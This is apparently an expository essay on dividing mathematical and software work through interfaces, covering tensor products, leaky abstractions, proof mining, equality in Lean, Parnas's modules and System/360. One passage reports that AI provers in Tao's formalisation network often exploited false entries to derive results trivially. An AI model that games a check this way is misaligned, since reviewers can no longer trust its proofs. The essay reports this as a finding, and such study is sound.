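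One could instead define the isomorphism using a basis, a set of vectors from which one can build every other vector in exactly one way. But then one would have to check that another basis gives the same isomorphism. Conrad writes one tensor in two bases. Its coefficients are 1, 2, −1 and −2 in one and −5/9, 1/9, 10/9 and −2/9 in the other, and it takes some calculation to see that they describe the same tensor. The universal property does not involve a basis, so there is no need to check that different bases agree.

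### What a universal property does not supply

The uniqueness argument does not show that a tensor product exists, because similar arguments work for things that don't exist. For example, there is no greatest whole number, but we can still prove that there is at most one. If m and n were both greatest, each would be at least as large as the other, so they would be equal.

Somebody therefore has to construct at least one tensor product. The usual method starts with a separate symbol for every pair (v, w) and forms all finite sums of multiples of these symbols. It then sets to zero every combination that bilinearity requires to be zero, such as the symbol for (v + v′, w) minus the symbols for (v, w) and (v′, w). If V and W are both ordinary three-dimensional space, the space of these sums has infinitely many dimensions, one for every pair of vectors, while the tensor product has nine. After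 showing that the construction works, Conrad tells readers to "forget the explicit construction" because thinking about it will confuse them. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto, also called *Tensor products*, identify several spaces of linear and bilinear maps that would work equally well.

Another task is to show that a particular element v⊗w is not zero. Working directly with the construction, one would have to prove that no combination of the many expressions set to zero produces the symbol for (v, w). Timothy Gowers, in *How to lose your fear of tensor products*, recommends looking for a bilinear map B for which B(v, w) is not zero. If there is one, v⊗w cannot be zero, because L(v⊗w) = B(v, w) and a linear map takes zero to zero. When v and w are both non-zero, we can extend each of them to a basis, set B(v, w) = 1, set B to zero on every other pair of basis vectors, and extend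 it bilinearly. This proof uses bases of V and W, but not the construction of V⊗W.

The check matters because a tensor product can vanish unexpectedly. One can form tensor products of remainders if multiplication by whole numbers replaces multiplication by arbitrary numbers. Let x be a remainder modulo 2 and y a remainder modulo 3. Then

x⊗y = 3(x⊗y) − 2(x⊗y) = x⊗(3y) − (2x)⊗y = 0,

because 3y is zero modulo 3 and 2x is zero modulo 2. Every element of this tensor product is therefore zero, even though neither of the original systems is trivial.

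These limits hardly affect the division of labour. One person can construct a tensor product and another can prove theorems from the property, and neither needs to see the other's work. But the person proving theorems still has to invent the right bilinear map, because the property doesn't provide a method for finding it.

### Whether the property could have come first

Tensor products existed long before anyone defined them this way. In Conrad's account, the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs introduced them in 1884 for vectors in three dimensions, as the "indeterminate product", and used them to study strain in solid bodies. Francis Murray and John von Neumann introduced the symbol ⊗ in 1936, and Hassler Whitney extended the idea to commutative groups in 1938. In 1948, Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under a shared name, introduced the version for modules, which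 generalise vector spaces.

The general idea of a universal property also grew out of particular constructions. Porst (2023), in *The history of the General Adjoint Functor Theorem*, traces it to free groups. The free group on a set of letters consists of strings of those letters and their inverses, where two strings are equal only if the group axioms require it. Any choice of where to send each letter in another group extends in exactly one way to a structure-preserving map from the whole free group. Algebraists first treated this property as an obvious consequence of the construction, but from the late 1920s they increasingly used it to describe free groups because it was easier to work with than strings. In the 1930s topologists found a similar property for a way of enlarging certain spaces into compact ones, and regarded it as an important theorem.

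Pierre Samuel's *On universal mappings and free topological groups* (1948) formulated the general problem and proved that many such objects exist. In the case of free groups, the proof starts from the fact that a set X can generate only a subgroup of limited size in any group. It therefore needs only one copy of each group up to that size, which avoids having to use all groups, which are too many to form a set. The proof multiplies these groups together, with one factor for each map from X into one of them, and sends X into the product by using all the maps at once. The subgroup that X generates in the product has the required property. Samuel's version covers many other structures, and Porst argues that it already contains the core of a central theorem of category theory published in 1964.

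Accounts differ about who deserves the credit. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Universal property*, Saunders Mac Lane was the first to exploit the idea, in *Duality for groups* (1950). Mac Lane credited Samuel with the "bold step" of formulating the general notion. Both claims can be true if Mac Lane was the first to use such descriptions systematically and Samuel the first to state the general pattern. Mac Lane also remarked that Bourbaki "just missed" a further concept, adjoint functors, in a 1948 appendix that Samuel probably wrote. Ellerman argues in *MacLane, Bourbaki, and Adjoints* that Samuel needed only to state the same problem with the arrows reversed and put the two halves together. That step looks small in hindsight, but it took ten years, until Daniel Kan published the concept in 1958.

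Logically, someone could have written down the universal property of the tensor product first, since it requires only vector spaces, linear maps and bilinear maps. Gowers shows how a reader might discover it by asking which values of a bilinear map determine all the others. When V and W both consist of pairs of numbers, some sets of four values are enough to determine the rest and others are not. Trying to say what distinguishes the two kinds of set leads to the tensor product in a series of fairly small steps, though Gowers chose the question knowing where it would lead.

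Free topological groups are a better example of the property coming first. In the early 1940s, Andrei Markov Jr. took the universal property of free groups and looked for topological groups, which also have a notion of nearness, with the analogous property. The construction came afterwards, and Shizuo Kakutani soon found a simpler one. Once mathematicians had recognised the property in one setting, they could use it as a specification in another and work on the construction separately.

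Markov was in Leningrad, under siege for much of that time, and Samuel took a doctorate at Princeton in 1947. They contributed to the same concept through published papers, which fits the idea that many people can make a concept if they share a memory. There is weaker evidence that they could do it through short, isolated tasks. Samuel had already adapted one of the earlier existence proofs in a doctoral thesis, and according to Porst, Markov's paper prompted the search for a general approach. Someone who had seen only one of the constructions would have had nothing to compare it with.

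## When hidden details must be reopened: limits, equality and leaky software

The rules for congruences and the universal property of the tensor product let people prove theorems without looking at what the definitions hide, but sometimes people have to look anyway. An interface whose users sometimes have to look at what it was meant to hide is called a leaky abstraction. The software developer Joel Spolsky popularized the idea in his 2002 essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, in which he claimed that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree.

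### Two ways to add up a table

One of Spolsky's examples, which *Leaky Abstraction* quotes, is a program that goes through a large table of numbers. Suppose the program has to add up all the whole numbers in a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Through the interface, the programmer gives a row and a column and gets back the number stored there. The program can work along each row in turn or down each column, and the total is the same either way.

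Behind the interface, the computer stores the rows one after another and moves them between disk and memory in blocks called pages. Suppose a page holds 500 numbers, so each row fills 20 pages, and memory has room for the 5,000 most recently used pages. The program that works by rows loads each of the 200,000 pages once. The program that works by columns needs a different page for every number in a column. By the time it reaches the bottom, the pages from the top are no longer in memory, so it has to load them again for the next column, which adds up to 100 million page loads. If each load takes a tenth of a millisecond, loading takes the first program 20 seconds and the second almost three hours.

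*Leaky Abstractions* (2002), a reply from the same week, objects that an abstraction is like a specification and cannot fail. If a program doesn't meet the specification, the program is wrong. If it does and the result is still unsatisfactory, somebody chose the wrong abstraction for the purpose. The table is an example of the second case, because its interface specifies which number comes back but not how long that takes. The programmer still has to find out about pages, but the objection suggests that the documentation could add that going along rows is fast. Programmers could then choose the right order without knowing why, though whoever maintains the table could no longer rearrange it without slowing other people's programs.

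HackerNoon points out that Spolsky's law, "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky", is hard to disprove, because one can dismiss any abstraction that doesn't leak as trivial, and even a slight leak counts as "to some degree". It is more useful to ask which hidden details people need back, and whether a better interface could have supplied them.

### What a limit leaves out

A function f(x) tends to L as x tends to a if, for every ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that f(x) is within ε of L whenever x is within δ of a but not equal to a. The number ε is the error allowed in the output, and δ is how close the input has to be to a. The definition requires only that a suitable δ exists.

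As a positive number x approaches 0, √x and 1/log₂(1/x) both tend to 0. √x falls below 0.01 once x is below 0.0001, but 1/log₂(1/x) does so only once x is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. This difference matters to someone choosing x on a computer, although someone proving theorems about limits can ignore it.

The missing information is often easy to put back. Suppose one person proves that f(x) tends to L as x tends to a, and reports a rule δ₁(ε) for finding a suitable δ. Another does the same for g(x) and M, with a rule δ₂(ε). Then f(x) + g(x) is within ε of L + M whenever x is within both δ₁(ε/2) and δ₂(ε/2) of a. Each person has to report a rule as well as the limit, but whoever combines the results doesn't need to see either proof. Kohlenbach (2022), in *Kreisel's 'shift of emphasis' and contemporary proof mining*, notes that the mathematician Errett Bishop often enriched concepts with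 data of this kind, which people usually have in practice.

In *Soft analysis, hard analysis, and the finite convergence principle* (2007), the mathematician Terence Tao distinguishes "hard" analysis, which deals with finite quantities and explicit bounds, from "soft" analysis, which deals with infinite objects and properties such as convergence. He argues that soft analysis is often a convenient abstraction of hard analysis, with the dependencies between quantities "efficiently concealed from view". But one soft concept can have several hard counterparts, and the obvious translation may be wrong.

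Tao's example is the theorem that a sequence of numbers converges if it never decreases and never exceeds 1. For any ε > 0, the sequence eventually reaches a point from which it rises by no more than ε in total. There is no bound on how long this takes that depends only on ε, because a sequence can stay at 0 for any length of time and then jump to 1.

Knowing the particular sequence may not help either. Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner (2007) point out in *Local stability of ergodic averages* that a program can generate such a sequence even when no program can calculate a bound on how fast it converges. The standard example relies on Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Number all programs 1, 2, 3, … and run them side by side. Start at 0, and add 2⁻ⁱ whenever program i stops. Suppose we could calculate, for every i, a stage after which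 the sequence would rise by less than 2⁻ⁱ in total. If program i were still running at that stage, it would never stop, because stopping would add 2⁻ⁱ. We could then tell which programs stop, which Turing proved impossible.

We can still get a useful bound if we ask for less. Tao shows that, for any ε and any function F, the sequence must change by at most ε between some N and N + F(N), where N is below a limit that depends only on ε and F. For example, suppose ε = 0.1 and F(N) = N, and consider the stretches from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on up to 1,024. If the sequence rose by more than 0.1 in each of these ten stretches, it would rise by more than 1 altogether, which is impossible. So for some N no greater than 512, it changes by at most 0.1 from N to 2N. Tao calls this metastability. The bounds can be enormous. With F(N) = 2ᴺ, the stretches end at 3, 11, 2,059 and then a number with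 620 digits.

### Proof mining

Kohlenbach points out that the logician Georg Kreisel had analysed the same example in the early 1950s. Kreisel wanted to know what people learn from a proof besides the fact that the theorem is true. Proof mining, the modern version of this programme, uses tools from logic to extract explicit bounds from proofs that don't mention any. Kohlenbach, who has worked on it since the late 1980s, says that the main method keeps the overall structure of a proof intact, so once people have analysed a lemma, they can reuse it when analysing other proofs.

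What they can extract depends on the problem. According to Kohlenbach, if a problem has only one solution, one can usually find a rate of convergence for methods that approach it. If there are several solutions, there is typically no computable rate, and one has to use metastability instead. For example, *On the finitary content of Dykstra's cyclic projections algorithm* (2023) analyzes a method for finding a point common to several convex sets. The paper gives bounds on metastability in general, but uniform rates of convergence only under an extra assumption about the sets, and argues that such rates are impossible without it.

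Avigad and colleagues study the averages of f, Tf, T²f and so on, where f is a vector and T is a linear map that never lengthens a vector. These averages always converge, but in general nobody can compute how fast from f and T alone. Avigad and colleagues prove that one extra number, the length of the limit, is always enough to compute a rate. Suppose T rotates the plane by some angle. If the angle is zero, the average stays at f. If it is tiny but not zero, the average stays near f for a long time and then shrinks to zero. Someone who can only measure the angle to more and more decimal places may never be sure which case they are in. But if they also know that the limit has length zero, they know that T really does rotate, and they can keep calculating until the average is small.

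A result from October 2026 shows how people can repair a whole proof this way. A self-avoiding walk is a path on a grid that never visits the same point twice. Hugo Duminil-Copin and Alan Hammond had proved that, for any fixed v > 0, a long walk of n steps gets as far as vn from its start with probability at most e^(−εn) for some ε > 0, but their proof gave no way to find ε. *Quantitative sub-ballisticity of self-avoiding walk on ℤᵈ* (Arikök, Panagiotis and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit value.

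The original proof needs to show that certain random pieces of a walk have infinite average length, and it does so by contradiction. Arikök and colleagues reorganise this part into two lemmas. If the average were finite, one lemma would give an endless chain of pieces a positive probability of staying inside a certain cone, while the other would make that probability zero. To extract a bound, they needed to know how positive the probability was. They reformulated the lemmas roughly as follows, where the average ignores pieces longer than some cutoff:

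- If the average is at most v, a chain of n pieces stays in the cone with probability at least f(v).
- If the average is at most v, then for any δ > 0 there is a number N(v, δ) such that a chain of that many pieces stays in the cone with probability less than δ.

Setting δ = f(v) and n = N(v, f(v)) makes the two conclusions contradict each other. The average must therefore exceed v once the cutoff is high enough, and the functions in the lemmas determine how high that is. The rest of the proof derives a value for ε from this.

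The work was still divisible after the repair, since each lemma had its own proof and only f, N and the cutoffs passed between them. But someone first had to choose these formulations. Arikök and colleagues credit logic with identifying the right ones, and say that proving them took several new mathematical ideas. An earlier version stayed closer to the original argument and gave a far worse bound, with a tower of exponentials instead of the final version's two.

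### Equality and canonical isomorphism

In algebra, the hidden detail is often an isomorphism. Most mathematicians would write ℝ² × ℝ = ℝ × ℝ² = ℝ³, although the elements of these sets look like ((a, b), c), (a, (b, c)) and (a, b, c) respectively. The elements match in an obvious way, so people treat the sets as equal. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard examines this habit in *Grothendieck's use of equality* (2024), after running into trouble with it in the proof assistant Lean.

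The trouble concerned localisations. A commutative ring is a system, such as the integers, in which one can add, subtract and multiply, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Localising a ring R at an element f means adding an inverse for f to get a ring called R[1/f]. If R is the integers, R[1/2] consists of the fractions whose denominator is a power of 2. To allow division by both 2 and 3, one can add an inverse for 6, or add an inverse for 2 and then another for 3. Both give the same fractions, but construct them as different objects. One twelfth in R[1/6] is an integer over a power of 6, such as 3/36, while in R[1/2][1/3] it is a fraction whose numerator is itself a fraction, such as ¼ over 3.

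In 2017 Kenny Lau, a first-year undergraduate, constructed localisations in Lean. In 2018 Chris Hughes, another first-year, proved a lemma about them. For the integers, a simple case is that a fraction must be a whole number if one can write it both with a power of 2 and with a power of 3 as its denominator. Buzzard wanted to use the lemma to prove a basic fact about schemes, the main objects of modern algebraic geometry. But Hughes had proved it for rings like R[1/fg], and Buzzard's argument produced rings like R[1/f][1/g]. Lean could not apply the lemma because these rings were not equal.

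Buzzard first transferred the result along the isomorphisms. This required many tedious lemmas to check that the various maps were compatible, and none of them was useful anywhere else. One of the maps subtracted two elements, so it did not preserve multiplication and the universal property of localisations didn't apply to it directly. Buzzard had to treat it as the difference of two maps that did preserve multiplication.

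The better repair was to change what the lemma assumed. Following a suggestion by Neil Strickland, Ramon Fernández Mir proved it in 2019 for any ring A, with a map from R to A, that meets three conditions. Here S is the set of elements that are to have inverses:

- Every element of S becomes invertible in A.
- Every element of A is a fraction, with an element of R on top and an element of S below.
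- An element r of R becomes zero in A exactly when rs = 0 for some s in S.

Both R[1/fg] and R[1/f][1/g] meet these conditions when S consists of the powers of fg, so the lemma applies to either. The third condition can be used to prove that an element stays non-zero, which is hard to do from the universal property alone because one has to find a suitable map, as with v⊗w. Textbooks use the explicit construction instead. Buzzard concludes that the usual universal property was a poor choice of interface here, and calls Strickland's characterisation new mathematics, in some sense.

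The gap is easy to miss on paper. In the first volume of their foundational work on algebraic geometry, Alexander Grothendieck and Jean Dieudonné used the word "canonical" hundreds of times without defining it, and wrote equals signs between rings that were only isomorphic. Buzzard repeats John Conway's joke that a map is canonical if you and the person in the next office write down the same one.

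Eckl (2026), in *Grothendieck's Equality vs Voevodsky's Equality*, explains that a different foundation for mathematics does not simply remove the problem. In homotopy type theory, an axiom called univalence makes equalities between two types correspond to the reversible matches between them. A set with two elements is then equal to itself in two ways, since one can leave the elements alone or swap them. People may therefore still have to keep track of which equality they are using, although Eckl argues that the theory makes such problems clearer and often makes the checks unnecessary.

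### Leaks that come back when the purpose changes

Adding information to the interface fixed most of these leaks, but each fix suits a particular purpose. Someone who wanted the table program to use less memory would need different information about how the computer stores the table.

Number theorists deal with this regularly. They often write estimates with an unspecified constant, which is enough to show that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott's 2013 proof for every odd number greater than 5 also required working out the constants and checking the smaller cases by computer. Whenever somebody improves an underlying estimate, the constants in later papers that rely on it become out of date. As IPAM's *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network* explains, estimates with unspecified constants usually survive a small slip, but a single arithmetic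 error can make every later explicit bound untrustworthy.

Tao started the network project in 2025 to put many of these papers into Lean together. *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (Tao, 2026) describes the goal as a "living spreadsheet", in which someone could change one estimate and update everything that depends on it within hours or days. This would fix the leak for many purposes at once. In May 2026, AI tools needed several hours to find a modified argument that worked, and did best when the change was small. A new question about the primes could still require details that nobody had thought to include.

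### What leaks cost when the work is divided

If leaks are rare, most work is still local, and Buzzard's own account supports this. A first course in analysis needs only the axioms for the real numbers. He does not believe that the loose use of equality is hiding errors in algebraic geometry, and in every case he knows of, people can fill the gaps. Reopening the details is also getting faster. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) reports that by June 2026 AI was completing almost every formalisation task in Tao's network within hours, where volunteers had taken weeks. So interfaces seem to make later work local for the purposes their designers had in mind, but nobody has measured how often people need something else from them.

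Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning" (quoted in Willison's *Leaky abstractions*, 2002). In an ordinary team, one person who knows how memory works can help everyone else. A worker with fifteen minutes and no access to colleagues can't learn what lies behind the interface, and may not realise that there is anything to learn. The slow table program gives the correct total, so only someone who times it on a large table will notice a problem. Hughes's lemma was also correct, and nobody saw that its form was unsuitable until Buzzard tried to use it.

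False statements are harder to notice. Tao's network includes many published results that nobody has yet proved in Lean, so that people can build on them in the meantime. Some were false because somebody had translated them incorrectly. Suppose an entry gives 2.3025 as an upper bound for the natural logarithm of 10, which is really 2.30258…. Together with a correct lower bound, this gives a contradiction, and from a contradiction one can prove anything. Tao reports that AI provers often exploited false entries in this way. Each step of such a proof follows from what the prover was given, so checking the steps would not reveal the mistake.

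Human reviewers usually caught the problem at once because the proof was suspiciously easy. In a few cases they noticed only when later, difficult results were also mysteriously easy to prove. A worker who sees only one statement and one task has no later results to compare with it. Some of the checking can also be divided, since the AI provers were good at finding simple counterexamples to false statements. However, when the project tried using them to search everything it had collected, Tao found the searches reasonably successful but "far from comprehensive".

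## Parnas's index program: why the obvious division into steps can be the wrong one

Limits and localisations caused trouble because their interfaces left out something people needed, but an interface can also include too much. The computer scientist David Parnas saw this during a year at Philips in the Netherlands that began in 1969. Over lunch Jan, who was building a compiler, asked Johan, the database expert, what code it should produce to open a file. Johan drew the layout of a block of data on a napkin, and Jan's team filed copies of it. Months later the layout changed, but nobody updated the napkin, and the two products didn't work together. In *The Secret History of Information Hiding*, Parnas (2002) recalls telling them at the time that they would be sorry, though he couldn't explain why or say what Jan should have had instead.

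His eventual answer was information hiding. Each module should hide a design decision from the other modules, and its interface should contain only what is unlikely to change. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, argued for this by comparing two designs for the same small program.

### Two ways to divide the same program

The program takes a list of lines and prints every rotation of every line in alphabetical order. To rotate a line, one moves its first word to the end, as many times as one likes. For the titles *Crime and Punishment* and *War and Peace*, the program prints:

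- and Peace War
- and Punishment Crime
- Crime and Punishment
- Peace War and
- Punishment Crime and
- War and Peace

Libraries used such indexes before computers could search full text, so that a reader who remembered only "Peace" could still find the book.

By a module, Parnas means a work assignment for one person or group. The obvious design has a module for each step of the processing:

- Input reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each memory cell.
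- Circular shift makes a table of the rotations. For each one, the table gives the number of the original line and the address where the rotation's first character is stored.
- The alphabetizer makes a second table with the same entries in alphabetical order.
- Output uses this table and the stored lines to print the index.
- Master control runs the other four in turn.

Small experiments suggested to Parnas that most programmers would divide the program roughly this way. The modules are small and easy to understand, but the programmers writing them must first agree on the exact layout of the stored lines and both tables.

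In the other design, each module hides a decision:

- Line storage holds the lines. Other modules can reach them only through functions such as CHAR(r, w, c), which gives character c of word w in line r.
- Input reads the lines and passes them to line storage.
- The circular shifter has similar functions, which work as if there were a second store containing every rotation.
- The alphabetizer has a function ITH(i), which gives the number of the rotation that comes ith in alphabetical order.
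- Output prints the index.
- Master control works much as before.

Suppose line 1 is *Crime and Punishment* and line 2 is *War and Peace*. Then CHAR(2, 3, 1) is P. The rotations of line 1 are numbered 1 to 3 and those of line 2 are numbered 4 to 6, so "and Peace War" is number 5. It comes first alphabetically, so ITH(1) = 5. To print the first entry, the output module calls ITH(1) and then gets the letters of rotation 5 from the circular shifter. Whoever writes the output module doesn't need to know whether rotation 5 is stored in memory or the shifter computes it letter by letter.

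The difference between the designs affects people more than it affects the computer. Both could use the same data layouts and algorithms, and Parnas points out that the finished programs could even be identical.

### What each change affects

Parnas lists five decisions that programmers might well want to reverse. For example, a large job may not fit in memory, and a small one may run faster if every character has its own memory cell.

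| Decision that changes | Modules affected in the design by steps | Modules affected in the information-hiding design |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into a cell | All | Line storage |
| Making a table of rotations instead of writing them out | Circular shift, alphabetizer, output | Circular shifter |
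| Sorting the whole list before printing | Alphabetizer, output | Alphabetizer |

The last change would be useful for spreading the work of sorting over the time it takes to print. In the information-hiding design, ITH can search for each entry when the output module requests it, and no other module has to change. In the design by steps, the author of the output module has assumed that a complete sorted table exists. If each of the five changes happened once, programmers would have to revise modules 16 times in the design by steps and five times in the information-hiding design.

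Parnas also expects people to be able to start working separately sooner, because a list of functions is easier to agree on than complicated tables. He expects them to be able to understand one module at a time, though he calls this a subjective judgement.

Parnas concludes that it is "almost always incorrect" to base the modules on a flowchart, a diagram of the steps in a process. Every step in making the index uses the stored lines, so a module for one step cannot hide how the program stores them. He recommends first listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then designing a module to hide each one.

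Parnas chose both the designs and the changes himself, so the comparison is not a neutral test. The program is also small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two, and Parnas called it "a poor example" for that reason in an earlier version of the paper (Parnas, 1971). That version also describes a translator for Markov algorithms, which are lists of rules for rewriting a string of symbols. The translator can be an interpreter, which applies the rules directly, or a compiler, which first turns them into machine code. The usual division into steps is different for each. Parnas's team had instead made separate modules for storing the rules, interpreting them, choosing the next one and changing the string. They found that these modules suited both kinds of translator, with most of the differences confined to rule interpretation. This is better evidence than the table, because they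 hadn't designed the modules with that change in mind.

### The cost of crossing boundaries

Information hiding can make a program slow. Sorting a thousand rotations takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, and each comparison needs at least one character from each of two rotations. The alphabetizer therefore makes at least 20,000 calls to the circular shifter, and each may require another call to line storage. In the design by steps, the alphabetizer reads characters directly from memory, and control passes between modules only a few times.

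Parnas warned that the information-hiding design would be much less efficient if every call went through the full procedure for switching between routines. He proposed a tool that lets programmers write separate functions but copies their code into the places that use it. Compilers now do this routinely, so the boundaries between functions may exist only in the source code that people read and revise.

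### What Parnas failed to hide

Parnas had already found a mistake in the information-hiding design when he published it. The circular shifter's interface specifies the order of the rotations, with all those of line 1 before those of line 2. To write the other modules, a programmer needs to know only that every rotation appears once and which line it came from. Without the rule about order, someone could write a circular shifter that produces the rotations alphabetically. The alphabetizer would then have nothing to sort, and ITH(i) would be i.

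Thirty years later he described a more serious flaw. Every module's author knew that a line is a series of words and a word is a series of characters. But comparing words letter by letter is slow, and the program does it again and again. It would be faster to sort the different words once and number them in order:

and = 1, Crime = 2, Peace = 3, Punishment = 4, War = 5.

"Peace War and" becomes 3, 5, 1 and "Punishment Crime and" becomes 4, 2, 1. Comparing 3 with 4 is enough to put the two phrases in order. Programmers could not make this improvement inside one module, because the interfaces are all defined in terms of characters.

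According to Parnas, only one person had ever noticed this flaw, although teachers were still using the program to illustrate information hiding. Nobody will find it by checking the output, because the index is correct, or by checking the design against Parnas's list of changes, because this change isn't on the list.

### Dependency matrices and the value of modules

Later researchers tried to make the comparison more precise with dependency matrices, also called design structure matrices. The rows and columns both list the decisions in a design, and a mark means that the row's decision depends on the column's. These matrices resemble Simon's table of heat flow between cubicles, but with marks instead of rates.

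Cai and Sullivan (2004), in *Software Design Spaces*, give a small example with two programs, A and B. At first, B's algorithm depends on how A stores its data, so B's programmer has to wait for A's. The two programmers can remove this dependence by agreeing on an interface:

| | Interface | A's data | B's algorithm | B's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | | | | |
| A's data | × | | | |
| B's algorithm | × | | | × |
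| B's data | | | × | |

B's algorithm and data still depend on each other, but one person can choose both. A and B do not depend on each other. The interface is a design rule, meaning a decision fixed in advance and visible to all designers so that they can work separately.

Cai and Sullivan computed matrices for both of Parnas's designs from logical descriptions of the possible choices. The design by steps is also modular, since people can write all five modules independently once they have fixed the design rules. But those rules include the layouts of the stored lines and the tables, which depend on the size of the input and how much memory the computer has. In the information-hiding design, none of the six interfaces depends on either. A larger input can therefore require changes to the design rules in the design by steps, but only to decisions inside modules in the information-hiding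 design. The matrix also suggests a small correction to Parnas's comparison, because master control doesn't depend on how the program stores the lines.

Cai and Sullivan were surprised to find that, in the information-hiding design, the choice of how to store lines was linked to the choice of how to store rotations. Suppose the program keeps packed lines in memory and writes out every rotation in full, which is sensible for a small input. If the lines move to disk because the input has become large, writing out every rotation may no longer be practical. Two people who never see each other's modules would then both have to respond. Cai and Sullivan consider the link arguably spurious, since using a disk doesn't make the input larger. But they add that a designer who finds disks too expensive might persuade the customer to accept smaller inputs, and then one decision really would affect the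 other.

Deciding whether modularity is worthwhile also requires estimating its benefits. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark's economics of design treats a module as an option. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* explains that designers of a modular system can replace an early solution with a better one without redesigning everything else. Suppose a system has two modules, and a new version of either is equally likely to be better by 1 or worse by 1. If designers can choose separately, they keep each new version only when it is better, so each attempt is worth ½ on average and the two together are worth 1. If they have to replace both modules or neither, the combined change is +2 a quarter of the time, 0 half the time and −2 a quarter of the time. They benefit only when the change is +2, so the two attempts together are worth ½ on average.

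Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001), in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, used this approach with dependency matrices to value the two index programs. Their results agreed with Parnas's conclusions. This shows that his argument can be expressed in economic terms, but it is not an independent test, because they used the same program he did. The method also requires someone to estimate how much each module might improve. Cai and Sullivan, in *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design*, later found that Baldwin and Clark's model had left out the cost that arises when one change forces a second, which then forces a third.

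Finding the dependencies was difficult even for such a small program. When Sullivan and colleagues drew the matrices by hand, they missed several dependencies and included two that did not exist. Computing the matrix for the information-hiding design took about 24 hours, and Cai and Sullivan proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so they did not expect any method to work well on every large design. Their method also requires a complete list of decisions at the start. Neither matrix has a separate entry for the decision to treat lines as series of words, so neither shows the flaw that Parnas described in 2002.

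### Splitting a question into its apparent steps

A worker in one of Ought's trees who had to make an index would probably delegate reading, rotating, sorting and printing, as most programmers would. Each task is short and has a clear result, but this division produces the design by steps. To produce the other design, the worker would have to think about what might change before delegating anything.

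Dividing by steps can work. When Christiano and colleagues split the shuffling problem into two halves, only the position of one item had to pass between them. If the format of the answers is that simple and nobody expects to change it, there is little to hide. A tree that answers a question only once also doesn't have to maintain its answer for years. But people often discover a false assumption halfway through a piece of reasoning. If a worker finds that the lines don't fit in memory, all the work that relied on their layout may have to start again. HCH can ignore this repeated work because it has unlimited workers, but a real system can't. Information hiding would also add overhead in a real system, since nobody can compile away the messages between workers.

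The better design depends on spotting decisions that a programmer could reasonably have made differently, like those on Parnas's list. This is easier than predicting the future. Some of the work could also be divided, with some workers suggesting changes and others checking which modules each change would affect, since filling in each cell of the table is a fairly small task. Someone would still have to propose the modules, and if all the workers assume that a line is a series of words, adding more of them who share that assumption is unlikely to produce a suggestion to change it.

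Parnas meant the method to be learnable. In an early course he divided a project into five modules and assigned each to a group of four students. Each student wrote a complete version of the group's module using a different method, so the versions could be combined into 4⁵ = 1,024 programs. Parnas tested 25 combinations at random, and eventually all of them ran. This is good evidence that people can write modules separately once the interfaces are set. But Parnas designed the interfaces himself, so the result doesn't show that his students could have designed them.

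There is some evidence that learning to design such interfaces is hard. Parnas reports that he can explain the principle, warn students against flowcharts, and watch them start with one an hour later. He says intuition is not enough and designers must study the whole class of programs they are working on. He himself had hidden details that never changed, and he warns that people can make the opposite mistake by assuming that something like the length of a phone number won't change. Even an engineer as experienced as Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360, at first rejected Parnas's approach and only later decided that Parnas had been right.

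The method may still be teachable. In *Revealing the Secrets of David Parnas*, Cunningham argues that programmers can still improve their designs by applying Parnas's ideas systematically, and recommends the two-phase procedure that Parnas and two colleagues published in 1981 for designing interfaces to hardware. Parnas also wanted researchers to publish standard designs for common devices, data structures and algorithms, so that fewer people would have to work out good interfaces for themselves. Programmers can also restructure a system after finding out what they should have hidden, as the developers of the Mozilla browser did.

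All these remedies depend on people passing on what they have learned, including the reasons for a design. Parnas saw companies where maintenance programmers undid good decisions because they could see no point in them and nobody had explained the reasons. When he explained the advantages of one such structure, a listener finally understood and replied, "Oh, too bad we changed it."

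## IBM's System/360: a few architects first, many designers afterwards

Parnas chose the interfaces before his students began writing their modules. On a large industrial project, somebody has to decide who will choose the interfaces and what everyone else should do in the meantime. IBM faced this decision twice in the 1960s while developing System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. A small group of architects specified the hardware, but a much larger group of programmers specified the operating system, OS/360. Fred Brooks, who managed the work, thought this explained why the hardware design was coherent and the operating system's was not.

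Brooks concluded that very few people should decide how a system looks to its users. The management scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark studied the same hardware but emphasised how people who had never met the architects later designed new parts for it.

### Conceptual integrity

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) says the most important goal in designing a system is conceptual integrity, which means that the system reflects one consistent set of design ideas. He gives Reims Cathedral as an example. In most European cathedrals, later builders followed new fashions or their own taste, so a Norman transept may stand next to a Gothic nave. At Reims, eight generations of builders gave up some of their own ideas to keep to the original plan. Brooks thought most software was far less unified than the mixed cathedrals, usually because many people had designed parts of it separately.

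Brooks's argument starts from ease of use. People have to learn about each of an operating system's many functions before it can save them any time. He estimates that describing a programming system to its users takes ten to twenty times as much text as describing the computer itself. Users have less to learn if every part follows the same principles. If one command for copying files takes the name of the original first and another takes the name of the copy first, people who use both have to keep looking up the order, even though either order would be fine by itself. Brooks therefore recommends leaving out a good feature if it doesn't fit the system's basic ideas, and starting again with different basic ideas if many important features don't fit.

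Brooks infers that the design must come from "one mind, or from a very small number of agreeing resonant minds". But a large system also takes many people to build. His solution is to separate architecture from implementation, where architecture is his word for the complete interface that users see. For example, about nine models of System/360 shared one architecture, although they worked quite differently inside.

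Implementers sometimes objected that the architects would have all the fun. Brooks replied that designing an implementation takes just as much invention, and that a fixed specification helps people concentrate on that work. He quotes the leader of a Cornell University group that built a compiler for the language PL/I. The group decided to leave the language unchanged because debates about improving it would have taken all their effort.

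### Ten architects or 150 programmers

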